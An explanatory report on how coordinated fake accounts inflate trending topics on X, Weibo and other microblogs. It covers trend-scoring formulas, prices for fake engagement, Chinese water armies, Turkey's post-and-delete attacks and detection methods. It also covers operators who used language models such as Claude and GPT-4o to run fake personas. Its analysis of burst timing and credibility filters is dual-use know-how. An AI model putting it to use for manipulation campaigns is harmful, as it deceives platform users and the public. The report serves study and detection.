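# How social bots and sockpuppet accounts inflate trending topics on microblogs

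## What a trending list measures and which accounts can distort it

A microblog is a service on which people publish short public posts and repost those of others. The best-known example is X, called Twitter until July 2023, and its main Chinese counterpart is Sina Weibo. Cao Zenghui, a senior vice president at Weibo, put its monthly users at 588 million in June 2025 and its daily posts at 105 million, according to 李 (2025), in *微博曹增辉*. Both platforms publish a trending list, a public ranking of the topics that the platform calculates are currently popular. An entry may be a name, a phrase or a hashtag, which is a term marked with # to tie a post to a subject.

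Cui and Kertész (2022) point out in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* that trending lists both show which topics are popular and make those topics more popular. That boost gives advertisers, political parties and governments a reason to get a topic onto the list by any means available. A false trend is a topic that reaches the list mainly because coordinated accounts pushed it there. Organic activity consists of the posts and reposts that users make of their own accord. Astroturfing is the wider practice of organising activity so that it looks like spontaneous public support.

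### Automated, fake and coordinated accounts

Ng and Carley (2025) observe in *What is a Social Media Bot?* that people now use the word "bot" loosely for any inauthentic user. This usage conflates three separate properties of an account: whether software runs it, whether its owner's identity is invented, and whether it acts together with other accounts.

Ng and Carley define a bot by automation alone, as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and dissolves relationships with other users. They object to earlier definitions that require malice, and give the example of CoronaUpdateBot, an automated account that posted public health information and whose name showed it was a bot. In the narrower sense that matters for false trends, a social bot is an account that software runs wholly or mostly and that presents itself as an ordinary user.

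A person runs a sockpuppet account under an invented identity, without needing software, and usually runs several. A compromised account has a real owner and real followers, but somebody else can also post from it. Paid posting services sell posts, reposts, likes, views or places on a trending list. In China, their workers are called a "water army". Some workers use their own accounts and others use invented ones.

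In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues analysed two campaigns which show that automation, fake identity and coordination do not always occur together. In Turkey, attackers posted hashtags in unison from tens of thousands of compromised accounts that belonged to real people. In India, party volunteers copied prepared messages into their personal accounts at an agreed time. The volunteers' accounts were neither automated nor fake, but their coordination still distorted the trending list.

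| Account | Who posts | Identity | Acts with others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly labelled bot | Software | Declared | Not usually |
| Social bot | Software, wholly or mostly | Usually invented | Often |
| Sockpuppet account | A person | Invented | Usually, with the same person's other accounts |
| Compromised account | An outsider, often through software | Real | Often |
| Water army worker | A paid person | Real or invented | Yes |
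| Campaign volunteer | An unpaid person | Real | Yes, when posting on a schedule |

A count of bots is therefore a poor measure of false activity. Ng and Carley ran the BotHunter classifier on about 200 million Twitter users across seven events. It labelled about 20% of them as bots on average, and 43% in the US elections data, the highest share. They suggest treating a share above 20% as a sign that bot operators are interested in a conversation. That is a sensible reason to look closer, but automated weather alerts would also raise the share, and the Indian volunteers would not have affected it.

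### What X takes as input

Twitter never published its full trending algorithm, but Schlessinger and colleagues quote a 2017 statement in which two of its engineers gave the general idea. The company considered the volume of a term and the diversity of the people and posts behind it, and looked for "organic volume increases above the norm". *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas and colleagues, 2019) reports that Twitter refreshed the list every five minutes, using posts from a limited time window. According to an archived Twitter help page, the list favours subjects that have just become popular over those with lasting popularity.

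X now gives more detail, though its help pages are undated. According to its *Trends Recommendations*, X first splits the text of posts into phrases, often the names of people, places or organisations. It attaches facts about the author to each phrase, such as location and account age. It then discards curse words, very common words and posts from accounts it does not consider credible, such as new accounts with few followers. It counts the remaining phrases in real time over several durations, and "statistical algorithms" turn the counts into a trend score. X does not disclose the algorithms or the durations.

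To build a user's personalised list, X first combines each topic's trend score with a measure of how closely the topic matches the user's interests, giving the match 50% more weight than the score. Machine learning models trained on users' clicks then reorder the topics to maximise engagement. The Trending tab instead shows what is popular in a geographic area and is the same for everyone who selects that area. In the European Union, X also leaves the trends beside the home timeline unpersonalised. The area list is the obvious target for someone who wants a whole country to see a false trend, because X does not filter it by users' interests.

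X's staff also monitor trends manually and may keep a term off the list if it breaks the platform's rules, contains profanity or invades the privacy of crime victims. These grounds don't cover inauthentic activity behind a topic, except where the platform's general rules do. The main defence at the level of the list is the credibility filter, but an old account with a following meets the criteria that X gives as its example. Hijacked accounts and accounts aged for sale are therefore more useful to a manipulator than new ones.

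### Why a new keyword is cheap to push

An invented formula shows what follows from measuring growth against a norm. It is only an illustration, because X does not publish the real one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{posts now} - \text{usual posts}}{\text{usual variation}}$$

Suppose a keyword usually appears in 20 posts an hour, give or take 5. If a manipulator adds 200 posts in one hour, the count rises to 220 and the score is (220 − 20) / 5 = 40. Now suppose the manipulator adds the same 200 posts to a keyword that usually appears in 2,000 posts an hour, give or take 200. The score is (2,200 − 2,000) / 200 = 1, which is ordinary for that keyword. To reach a score of 40 for the second keyword, the manipulator would need to add 8,000 posts.

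If the list ranked topics by raw volume instead, the small keyword, with 220 posts, would remain far below the large one, with 2,000. Comparing each topic with its own past keeps perennially popular words from filling the list, but it also makes it easier for obscure or newly coined words to trend.

Timing matters as much as volume. Spreading the 200 posts over ten hours adds only 20 posts to each hour, and the small keyword never scores above 4. Repeating the full burst every hour raises the norm towards 220, so the score sinks back towards zero. The most efficient plan is a single sharp burst, which requires many accounts to act at once. If the platform does not subtract deleted posts, the accounts can then delete theirs without lowering the score.

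Real platforms use the same kind of comparison. The photo-sharing service Instagram has described how it identifies a trend by measuring how far current activity exceeds an estimate of expected activity. Mastodon, a microblog that runs on many independent servers, goes further and publishes its code. Its score for a hashtag is

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

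where both terms count accounts and not posts. This is the toy score squared, with the square root of the expected count in place of the usual variation. If 200 extra accounts join a hashtag that 20 accounts normally use, the score is 200² / 20 = 2,000. If they join one that 2,000 accounts normally use, it is 20. The advantage of the obscure hashtag is a factor of 100 here, against 40 in the toy example.

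Mastodon's code also contains some countermeasures. It counts accounts rather than posts, so an account that posts 200 times adds no more than one that posts once. It computes no score until a minimum number of unique accounts have used a hashtag, which stops a smaller group from making an almost unused hashtag trend. When a topic reaches a set rank, Mastodon requests a human review. A manipulator with enough separate accounts can still reach the minimum, so these measures make a false trend harder to create but do not remove the bias towards new words.

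Bluesky, a newer rival to X, launched a list of trending topics in December 2024, at first only in English. Users worried that automated accounts would manipulate it. Developers replied that the platform's open-source code made the trending algorithm transparent, according to PPC Land's *Bluesky launches trending topics feature*. But Bluesky's public server code requests a finished list from a separate topics service and passes it on to the user, so it doesn't show how the list is calculated.

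### Weibo's Hot Search List

Weibo's approach has changed several times. Its list of 2011 ranked keywords by how often they had appeared in the last hour, a measure of volume with no baseline. In 2014 the company launched a real-time Hot Search List that it updated every ten minutes, and in 2017 it moved to an update every minute. The list shows about 50 hashtags, and for years Weibo sold one or two of the places as advertisements. Critics accused it of profiting from an opaque ranking. On 23 August 2021 the company responded by publishing a rule for the "hotness" *H* of a hashtag, which Cui and Kertész reproduce:

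$$H = (S + D + R) \times I$$

*S* is the number of searches for the term, including both typed searches and click-throughs. *D* is discussion, meaning original posts and reposts. *R* is how many times users read the posts, and *I* is the rate at which users interact with the hashtag's search results page.

Because the formula multiplies the other terms by the interaction rate, a change in that rate can affect hotness more than a batch of false posts does. Suppose a hashtag has values of 1,000 for searches, 500 for discussion, 8,500 for readings and 0.1 for the interaction rate, which gives a hotness of 1,000. Adding 500 false posts raises the hotness to 1,050, while doubling the interaction rate raises it to 2,000. If the formula describes the ranking fairly, a manipulator on Weibo has reason to buy searches, readings and clicks as well as posts. The published version omits the time window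 and the units, so nobody outside the company can calculate what a given rank would cost.

Two patterns in the list also give good reason to doubt that the formula alone decides the ranking. Cui and Kertész recorded the list every five minutes from 22 May to 29 September 2020, removed the advertisements and tracked the top 48 hashtags. Almost no new hashtags entered between midnight and 7 a.m., although users' own activity fell much less sharply overnight. Some hashtags entered at a high rank and soon vanished, and most of those concerned celebrities, games or television programmes.

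Cui and Kertész's most telling evidence comes from rank diversity, the number of different hashtags that occupy a given rank over a period. On a list that changes freely, this number should vary smoothly from one rank to the next. On Weibo it dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33. Cui and Kertész reproduced the dips in a simulation by placing an "anchor" at a chosen rank, which made it hard for topics below to rise past it and for topics above to fall. Hashtags on international politics were over-represented among those that stayed for more than two hours at ranks 8, 28 and 33.

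Cui and Kertész acknowledge that rank data cannot show who intervened. Bots or a water army could in principle disturb the list too, but an outside group would find it very hard to hold a topic at exactly rank 28 while the topics around it moved, so the platform itself is the more likely source. The observations predate the published formula and some later reforms, so they do not establish how Weibo runs the list now. However, they do show that a strange movement on the Hot Search List is not, by itself, evidence of false accounts.

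The calculation has not become much clearer since. *从公共镜像到算法商品* (吴 and 王, 2025) still describes the algorithms behind Chinese hot lists as black boxes that leave room for manipulation. In 2025, Weibo added a stream of hot-topic posts to its discovery page for readers who want more than the fast-moving list gives them.

### Which factors predict a trend

Outsiders can also work backwards from the topics that reach the list. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2017), in *Twitter Trends Manipulation*, collected more than 69 million posts from 5 million accounts during two periods in the summer and autumn of 2013. They chose 11 hashtags with no link to a news event, such as #ImSingleBecause and #tgif, and divided the activity on each into half-hour slots. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, to predict from the preceding slots whether a hashtag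 would trend. Half of the training examples came from moments when the hashtag was trending, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

The researchers tested five factors separately. The best predictors of trending were the participating accounts' total number of followers and the total number of posts those accounts had ever made, followed by the number of posts on the topic and the number of participating accounts. Mentions, which included reposts, were the worst predictor, with an accuracy of at most 68%.

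This ordering makes compromised accounts more useful to a manipulator than new social bots, which lack followers and a posting history. The result is tentative, because each extra account adds its own followers and past posts to the totals, and testing one factor at a time cannot separate their effects from that of the number of accounts. Eleven hashtags are also a small sample, and Twitter has changed its algorithm since 2013. However, X's current practice of discarding new accounts with few followers is consistent with the result.

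Zhang and colleagues looked for manipulation in the hashtag #ThrowbackThursday. They modelled each half-hour's activity as the result of influence from earlier half-hours. The model explained 70.5% of the variation overall and 99.5% once they left out one large spike, which they attributed to manipulation. This is weak evidence, because leaving out the points that fit worst improves almost any model, and a hashtag about Thursdays can surge once a week without manipulation. Twitter had suspended 118 of the 4,055 accounts in the spike, or about 3%, two months later.

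Their comparison of suspended accounts with authenticated ones, whose identity Twitter had confirmed, is more informative. For five of the 11 hashtags, the activity of suspended accounts predicted trending better than that of authenticated accounts. In three of those five, however, the peaks of suspended accounts tended to follow the authenticated peaks, probably because spammers were joining topics that were already rising rather than creating the trend. In the other two, the peaks interleaved, and the data do not show which group made the hashtag trend.

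Zhang and colleagues also simulated a change in timing by merging two or three neighbouring peaks of activity into one. The total volume stayed the same, but their classifier predicted several times as many trends.

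## Who sells posts, reposts and accounts, and at what price

Buyers of fake activity rarely deal directly with whoever produces it. For a small order, the buyer uses a web shop called an SMM (social media marketing) panel to choose a platform, a type of engagement and a quantity. The shop passes the order to a supplier, who may pass it on again. For a larger campaign, a client hires a public relations agency, which plans the posts and recruits people to publish them. In both cases, the activity comes from accounts that someone has registered in bulk, hijacked or paid a person to use.

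Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, recorded the listings of 58 panels every day from March to August 2020. They counted about 61,000 separate offers for 59 platforms, but many panels were reselling each other's services. Descriptions matched word for word, sometimes including the spelling mistakes, while the prices differed. A Google Business review cost from $1.40 to $18. Some panels even sold a complete panel, with hosting and a website, to customers who wanted to start one. Because of this reselling, a single panel's price is poor evidence of what the activity costs to supply.

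Sellers of false engagement advertise openly. *DarkGram* (2024) examined 68 channels on the messaging service Telegram that advertised it, and found links to 4,051 websites selling it for 51 platforms. An early investigation by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, found paid advertisements for such services on Google and Bing. Prices were significantly higher on the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach, than on the open internet.

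Panels let buyers choose the country and sometimes the gender of the accounts. "Drip" delivery spreads an order over days so that growth looks natural, and "refill" means that the seller replaces whatever the platform removes. Both suit customers who want a lasting follower count. Customers who want a false trend need a sudden burst and would choose the "instant" option. They appear to be in the minority, since Nevado-Catalán and colleagues also studied underground forums and found 407 offers of Twitter followers there but only 45 of reposts.

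### Bulk-registered and hijacked accounts

Registering an account usually requires a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Sellers receive these codes through SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards, and charge for each verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks these charges on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, verifying an account on X cost $0.10 on average worldwide.

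Prices vary far more between countries. The average price across platforms was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. Buyers can often avoid the expensive countries because an account registered in one country can post about another. X has begun to label accounts with their country of origin, but many vendors sell ways around these labels.

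The cheapest verification can be poor value because success rates vary widely between providers. When the Cambridge team tried to verify false US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, which carry data that identifies them as bulk business lines, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

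Accounts that sell reposts often receive none themselves. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) analysed two sets of such accounts from the black market and found that 58% in one set and 98.2% in the other had never been reposted. These accounts can still raise a repost count, but they are the sort that X's credibility filter should discard when it calculates trends.

Hijacked accounts are more likely to pass such a filter, and Turkey's false trends are the clearest case of a business built on them. Elsewhere, the supply of hijacked accounts is hard to measure. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues name botnets, networks of infected devices, as the main suppliers behind the panels, but an infected device may only provide the internet connection for invented accounts. They also found that sellers used the label "real" in listings so loosely that it could cover stolen accounts, paid users or well-made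 fakes.

Some genuine users also join schemes in which members repost each other's messages without payment. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* looked for signs of these exchanges among its black-market accounts and found none, though members might have deleted their reposts before the data was collected.

### Chinese water armies, 2009 to 2011

*Battling the Internet Water Army* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes how paid posting worked in China at the time. One of the researchers registered on a recruitment website and worked as a paid poster. The site gave him a list of missions with instructions for what to write, and normally allowed three hours for each. Staff checked the results before paying, and a post failed if the target website had deleted it. Posters had to spread their articles over different forums and were not allowed to copy other users' replies.

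For a large event, a public relations company put a project manager in charge of four teams. The first planned the schedule and distributed the account names. The second, often made up of students and unemployed people, did the posting. The third built relationships with the target websites' administrators so that they would leave the posts up, and sometimes paid them a bonus to highlight the posts. The fourth created accounts in bulk and hired good writers to prepare templates.

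Posters earned 30 or 50 cents for each validated post. If these were Chinese cents, 50 were worth about 8 US cents, which would fit the other evidence on pay.

The best-known case that Chen and colleagues describe took place on a forum for players of the game *World of Warcraft*. On 16 July 2009 someone posted an empty message titled "Junpeng Jia, your mother asked you to go back home for dinner!" Within two days it had 300,621 replies and more than 7 million clicks. A Beijing agency later said it had staged the event to keep players interested while the game was offline, using more than 800 posters and nearly 20,000 account names, or about 25 per poster. The agency had an interest in advertising its success, and the figures do not show how many of the replies came from its posters rather than from ordinary players.

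Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Serf and Turf*, measured the trade using the full public campaign histories of Zhubajie and Sandaha, two websites that connected customers directly with workers. A customer posted a campaign and deposited the money, and workers did the tasks and submitted links or screenshots as proof. Once the customer accepted the work, the site kept 20% of the money and paid the workers the rest. Together the sites had hosted about 79,000 campaigns and 180,000 workers. Wang and colleagues put total spending at more than $4 million over five years, although the sums they list for the two sites add up to about $3.2 million.

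Most accepted submissions earned $0.11. Nearly 70% of workers made less than a dollar in total, while the top 5% earned 80% of the money. These regulars handled many accounts by hand. On Weibo, the busiest 1% of workers each controlled at least 100. Their accounts were hard to distinguish from normal users' because they posted about as often and had roughly as many followers as accounts they followed. Only 2% of the workers' Weibo accounts had become inaccessible by the time of the study, presumably because Weibo had banned them.

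Microblog campaigns made up 5% of Zhubajie's total but were growing by 47% a month, faster than any other large category. They cost $12 each on average. In the most common type, the customer published a post and paid workers to repost it.

To test the service, Wang and colleagues ordered harmless advertisements with a budget of $15 each, including three on Weibo. Workers submitted 47 posts in 45 minutes for an iPhone dealer, 108 in three hours for a holiday in the Maldives, and 131 in two hours for a raffle. The posts were delivered to followers' timelines about 728,000 times, counting duplicates, and drew 279 clicks, at a cost of about $0.16 each.

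That was poor value as advertising compared with the $0.01 that Wang and colleagues quote for a click on an ordinary web advertisement, but it was a quick and cheap way to get coordinated posts. At the Maldives rate, a burst of 200 posts would have cost about $31. It would probably not have put a term on Weibo's list, which ranked keywords by raw frequency in 2011, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

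Another order, for 300 posts about an amusement park, allowed one submission per worker account. Only 204 posts arrived, 191 of them on the first day, although nearly a hundred paid tasks remained open. Wang and colleagues concluded that Zhubajie had about 200 active Weibo workers. A larger burst of posts therefore depended on regular workers using the multiple accounts they held.

These commercial workers are not the same as the "50 cent party", the commentators whom the Chinese government is said to pay for supportive posts. Yang, Yang and Wilson's *Penny for Your Thoughts* (2015) searched 26 million Weibo messages from 2012 and 2013 for large-scale paid political posting and found no evidence of it.

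### What €252 bought in 2025

The best current evidence comes from an experiment that NATO StratCom COE has repeated since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. They then ordered engagement for the posts from ten sellers and tracked what arrived and how long it lasted.

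For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares (reposts or their equivalents). They traced the activity to 30,011 accounts. The average price was €2.54 per 1,000 engagements of all kinds, but this is approximate because the report lists the same €252, and almost the same number of comments, for a separate test with paid advertisements, so the totals may overlap. The cryptocurrency payments to the ten sellers came to about $230, which suggests that the €252 total is roughly the right size.

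Views on X were far cheaper than the average, at €10 for 156,000, or about €0.06 per 1,000. The report gives no unit price for reposts, but its totals imply that 1,000 shares cost at most €15.73 on average across the seven platforms. This maximum assumes that all the likes, views and comments were free.

Reposts on X probably cost more than that average, since X had become the most expensive platform for a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers. *Fake engagement* (2026), a price survey by the privacy software company Surfshark, put 1,000 reposts on X at $27 in August 2026, which works out to $5.40 for 200. The survey covers only two shops, and they look expensive, since their cheapest views on any platform cost $1.40 per 1,000, roughly 20 times what Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid on X.

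Sellers completed an average of 76.5% of orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. Orders on TikTok and Instagram arrived fastest, mostly within two days, followed by those on X and YouTube. Orders on the Russian network VKontakte were the slowest. The researchers interpret slow delivery as a sign that a platform is catching some of the activity as it arrives.

They counted the surviving engagement after four weeks and the surviving accounts after five:

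| Platform | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement still online, 2025 | Engagement still online, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 100% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested |

The platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the false accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Removing an account does not always remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the false accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and on Bluesky all of the engagement remained after more than half the accounts were gone.

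X removed the largest share of the engagement of any platform and the second-largest share of the accounts. But when the researchers reported a sample of the false accounts that had delivered their orders, X had removed only 2.5% of them five days later, while Facebook had removed nearly a quarter, the highest share. Most platforms still did better than in the first round of the experiment, when NATO StratCom COE found more than 95% of reported accounts still active after three weeks.

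Creating fake accounts on X was not especially hard either. The researchers used their own software to register accounts there automatically, with a paid service to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the researchers' automated accounts at once. Ready-made fake accounts for X sold for little more than one euro cent each, which made X and Instagram the cheapest of the seven platforms. That price is well below the Cambridge price for a single verification, but the Cambridge figure averages all countries, including expensive ones.

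For someone who wants a false trend, delivery speed matters more than X's record on removal, because a platform that deletes half of the activity over the following month has acted too late to keep a topic off the trending list. X was only average on delivery speed. The experiment counted likes, views, comments and shares on single posts, but did not test whether the same accounts could make a keyword trend.

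The separate advertising test produced 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. The researchers then bought comments on the advertisements for €121. Instagram let through more than three times as many comments as they had ordered, X about a quarter of the number ordered, and TikTok none.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues examined what else the false accounts promoted. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams and commercial material, but accounts on X had also reposted attacks on the Biden administration and praise for the Chinese military. Sellers thus use the same stock of accounts for both commercial and political customers.

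Latvia's financial intelligence unit could trace only four of the ten payments to a seller's own address. The others went through payment services that pool many customers' money. One Russian seller's address had received about $265,000 in 26 months, and a British seller's address had received about $124,000 in 28 months. These are minimum figures because sellers can use several addresses, but they suggest small businesses with a steady flow of modest orders.

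### What language models change

Before chatbots, text was the expensive part of a false campaign. In the 2020 listings that Nevado-Catalán and colleagues collected, the median price was $0.08 for 1,000 Instagram views and $1.43 for 1,000 likes, but $25 for 1,000 comments. Software could click a button, but a plausible comment might need a human writer. The researchers already wondered whether automatic text would remove that cost. Average prices for "custom" comments did not differ clearly from those for other comments, despite the premium implied by sellers' catalogues, although more of the custom comments were very expensive.

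A language model can now write a thousand different comments on request, a job water armies gave to template writers. Varied wording also makes accounts harder to detect by matching their text. It is not clear that buyers pay less as a result. In Surfshark's 2026 survey, comments were still the most expensive product, at $93 per 1,000 on YouTube and $287 on Facebook, even though they were random positive remarks. The survey covered different shops from the 2020 panels, so the two sets of prices do not show a trend. But the prices suggest that sellers still charge for something other than writing, most likely accounts that survive long enough to post.

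The larger change is in the cost of running personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who used the Claude model to manage more than 100 false accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used it to write in each persona's voice and language, and to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post by a real user. Previously, a human team would have had to make those decisions account by account. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they published went viral. The operator was aiming for a long-term presence rather than sudden attention.

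Some operators have used OpenAI's models for more routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one group that asked ChatGPT for social media posts, code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and help with their work reports. In another 2026 case, OpenAI banned accounts, very likely from Russia, that had generated comments for X, Facebook and other sites, though the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

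Banning such customers has a limited effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose activity OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The companies' reports cover only misuse caught on their own services. They would miss an operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer, so they are not enough to establish how common the practice is.

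Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how much of this an outsider could automate. They stored prompts in a spreadsheet, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the posts and an image service draw the same character each time, and connected both to a commercial publishing tool. Once set up, the system posted to all seven platforms without human help. Ten euros paid for thousands of images or hundreds of videos. The test ran on the real platforms with products that anyone can buy.

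Models help less with false trends, because a burst of posts needs the same keyword many times and the words around it hardly matter. They help more with the preparation, by giving accounts a plausible history before the burst so that the accounts look credible to a filter. The more sophisticated operators may also be moving away from hashtags. An analysis by the detection company Cyabra, included in the NATO StratCom COE report, found that newer false accounts used fewer hashtags and instead left relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra sells protection against such accounts and identified them with its proprietary system, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

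So far, only simulations have shown language models planning a hashtag campaign among themselves. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 accounts, all run by language models. Ten were instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

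In one version the ten operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their allies were, and in a third they met every five rounds to review results and agree on tactics. Closer organisation made them repost the same material more consistently, and the hashtag spread earlier and further. Telling the operators who their allies were produced almost as much coordination as the meetings did.

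If this held on a real platform, a client could do without the project manager as well as the writers. The simulation gives little reason to expect that, because its "ordinary users" were also language models. It also left out the main costs of the real trade, obtaining accounts and keeping them from being banned.

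## Fake trends in Turkey made with posts deleted within minutes

Sellers of false trends in Turkey posted from real people's hijacked accounts as well as invented ones, and deleted the posts within minutes, before the owners were likely to notice. Twitter's trending algorithm still counted deleted posts, so the keywords they promoted trended anyway. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, which four researchers at the Swiss university EPFL first released in 2019 and revised in 2021, was the first large-scale study of false trends. It covers the trade from June 2015, the date of the earliest known attack, to September 2019.

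### What an attack looks like

Hundreds of accounts under one seller's control each post the same keyword once, at nearly the same moment. Software surrounds the keyword with a few words picked at random from a Turkish word list. One filler text translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Some of the words are so rare that a native speaker might need a dictionary. The accounts then delete the posts, usually within ten minutes.

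A user who clicks on the keyword once it is trending often finds none of the posts that made it trend. The researchers see this partly as a service to the client, whose own posts can then appear first in the search results.

They call this an ephemeral astroturfing attack and define it formally. Let *p* be the time at which an account publishes a post and *d* the time at which it deletes the post. An attack is a set of posts containing one keyword that meets five conditions:

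1. The set contains more than a minimum number of posts, $\kappa$.
2. The accounts publish all the posts close together, so that the latest *p* minus the earliest *p* is less than $\alpha_p$.
3. Each post consists of the keyword and some prepared or generated text that gets past the platform's spam filters.
4. The accounts delete all the posts close together, so that the latest *d* minus the earliest *d* is less than $\alpha_d$.
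5. No post stays up for long: *d* − *p* is less than $\theta$ for every post.

Any burst of astroturfing would meet the first three conditions, and only the deletions are new. Conditions 2 and 5 already confine the deletions to a window of $\alpha_p + \theta$, so condition 4 matters only if $\alpha_d$ is shorter than that. The definition leaves the thresholds open. In the attacks the researchers labelled by hand, posting and deleting each took a few minutes at most, with a few exceptions. Some posts survived for hours, perhaps because of faults in the sellers' software.

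Twitter counted posts when they appeared and did not check for deletions before publishing its list of trends. Security engineers call this a "time of check to time of use" flaw, in which a system relies on data that has changed since the system checked it.

Older attacks in Turkey were easier to spot. In 2014, sellers often inserted the keyword into famous quotations, or cut up a story and posted the pieces, sometimes in their original order. According to Turkish news reports, Twitter began to restrict such posts around that time, and the researchers suggest these restrictions pushed sellers to post random words and then delete them. By 2017, this had become the main method.

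### How the researchers measured it

Outsiders could not have uncovered the practice with an ordinary search, because the posts are deleted before they know which keyword to search for. The researchers gained access through the sellers' own advertising. Some false trends promoted a scheme that offered free followers to users who entered their Twitter password. The researchers suspected that the scheme was harvesting accounts, so they signed up a bait account (a honeypot). The account began posting and deleting nonsense about keywords that were about to trend, and did so 563 times in six months before they withdrew it.

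These posts certainly came from the attackers, so the researchers used them to derive three rules for identifying filler. A filler post has between two and nine words, begins with a lower-case letter, and contains only letters, apart from any parentheses or emoji. Together, the rules matched 92.9% of the roughly 5,500 attack posts the researchers had labelled by hand.

The researchers searched past posts in a 1% sample of all Twitter posts, which Twitter had released in real time and the Internet Archive had saved. The sample includes deletion notices with exact times. Twitter confirmed that these notices record deletions by users, not removals by its own staff. Another source listed every keyword that had trended in Turkey since July 2013.

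The researchers drew one trend at random for each day, 2,010 in all, and read the first ten posts in the sample that contained it. They classed a trend as attacked if the accounts had deleted those posts quickly and the text followed an automatic pattern. They found 182 attacked trends. Two of the researchers labelled 200 trends separately, and their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

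That was too few examples to train a classifier, so they labelled another 4,255 trends from 2017 onwards and found about 840 that sellers had attacked. They used the earlier 80% of these trends to train a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The finished tree had only two:

- Does the sample contain at least four deleted filler posts with the keyword?
- Did the accounts delete more than 45% of all the filler posts with the keyword?

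If the answer to both is yes, the tree classes the trend as attacked. One table in the paper gives the second threshold as 68%, but the lead researcher also used 45% in a follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023). The test set had 195 attacked trends and 656 others, all from February 2019 or later. Every trend the tree flagged was a real attack (100% precision), and it found 98.9% of the attacks.

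Two questions were enough because ordinary users rarely do anything like this. Four posts in a 1% sample represent about 400 on the whole platform, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for 400 accounts to combine one keyword with random dictionary words and then delete the posts. Among deleted posts unrelated to any trend, only 2.3% matched the filler rules. The sellers also had no reason to change a method that worked.

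However, the scores are not fully independent of the labelling, because in the second round the researchers were already looking for bursts of deleted filler posts. The tree largely relearned the criterion they had used to label the data. It reliably detects this one method, but the test does not measure how well it would find fake trends made in other ways.

A version of the tree that ignored the wording also reached 100% precision, with a recall of 95.7%, which suggests that the result does not depend on the filler rules. This version looked for deletions only among posts without links, mentions or hashtags other than the keyword. Counting deletions of every kind found only 64.2% of the attacks. The pattern is distinctive enough that *Large Engagement Networks for Classifying Coordinated Campaigns and Organic Twitter Trends* (Gopalakrishnan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used these attacks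 as its verified examples of coordinated campaigns.

### How well the attacks worked

The tree found 32,895 attacked trends over the whole period from June 2015 to September 2019, or about 21 a day. This total counts a keyword again on each day that it trends, and it includes 19,485 different keywords. The researchers traced the deleted filler posts to 108,682 accounts.

To time the attacks more precisely, the researchers recorded the top 50 trends in Turkey and worldwide every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019. In 1,166 of 1,650 cases (about 71%), the attackers had deleted all their posts before the keyword entered the trends list. This is the clearest evidence that Twitter was not checking for deletions.

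There is also evidence that the attacks caused the trends. In 90.6% of cases, posts that the accounts deleted the same day made up at least half of all posts about the keyword before it trended. Sellers rarely promoted a topic that was already rising. In 37 cases, most of the filler arrived after the keyword had entered the list, typically at about rank 32, and 35 of those keywords then climbed into the top ten.

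Attacked keywords trended about five minutes after the typical post about them, which was as fast as Twitter refreshed the list. For other trends, the median was 63 minutes. Most attacked keywords entered directly in the top five, while other trends entered at almost every rank about equally often. Attacked keywords stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten. The initial burst may not fully explain this difference, since sellers sometimes attacked the same keyword again and real users took up some of the topics.

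Attacked trends mostly entered the trending list at night, while other trends tended to enter in the morning. The researchers suggest that sellers may have wanted to avoid competing with the day's news, or to reach users when more of them were browsing.

The accounts also gave false locations, perhaps to make a topic look national. Posts about attacked trends made up 25.3% of the posts in the trend data but 77.6% of those with a location attached. Of the 5,000 accounts the researchers followed, 384 posted from at least two places within a week. Judging by these locations, each had travelled an average of 24,582 kilometres.

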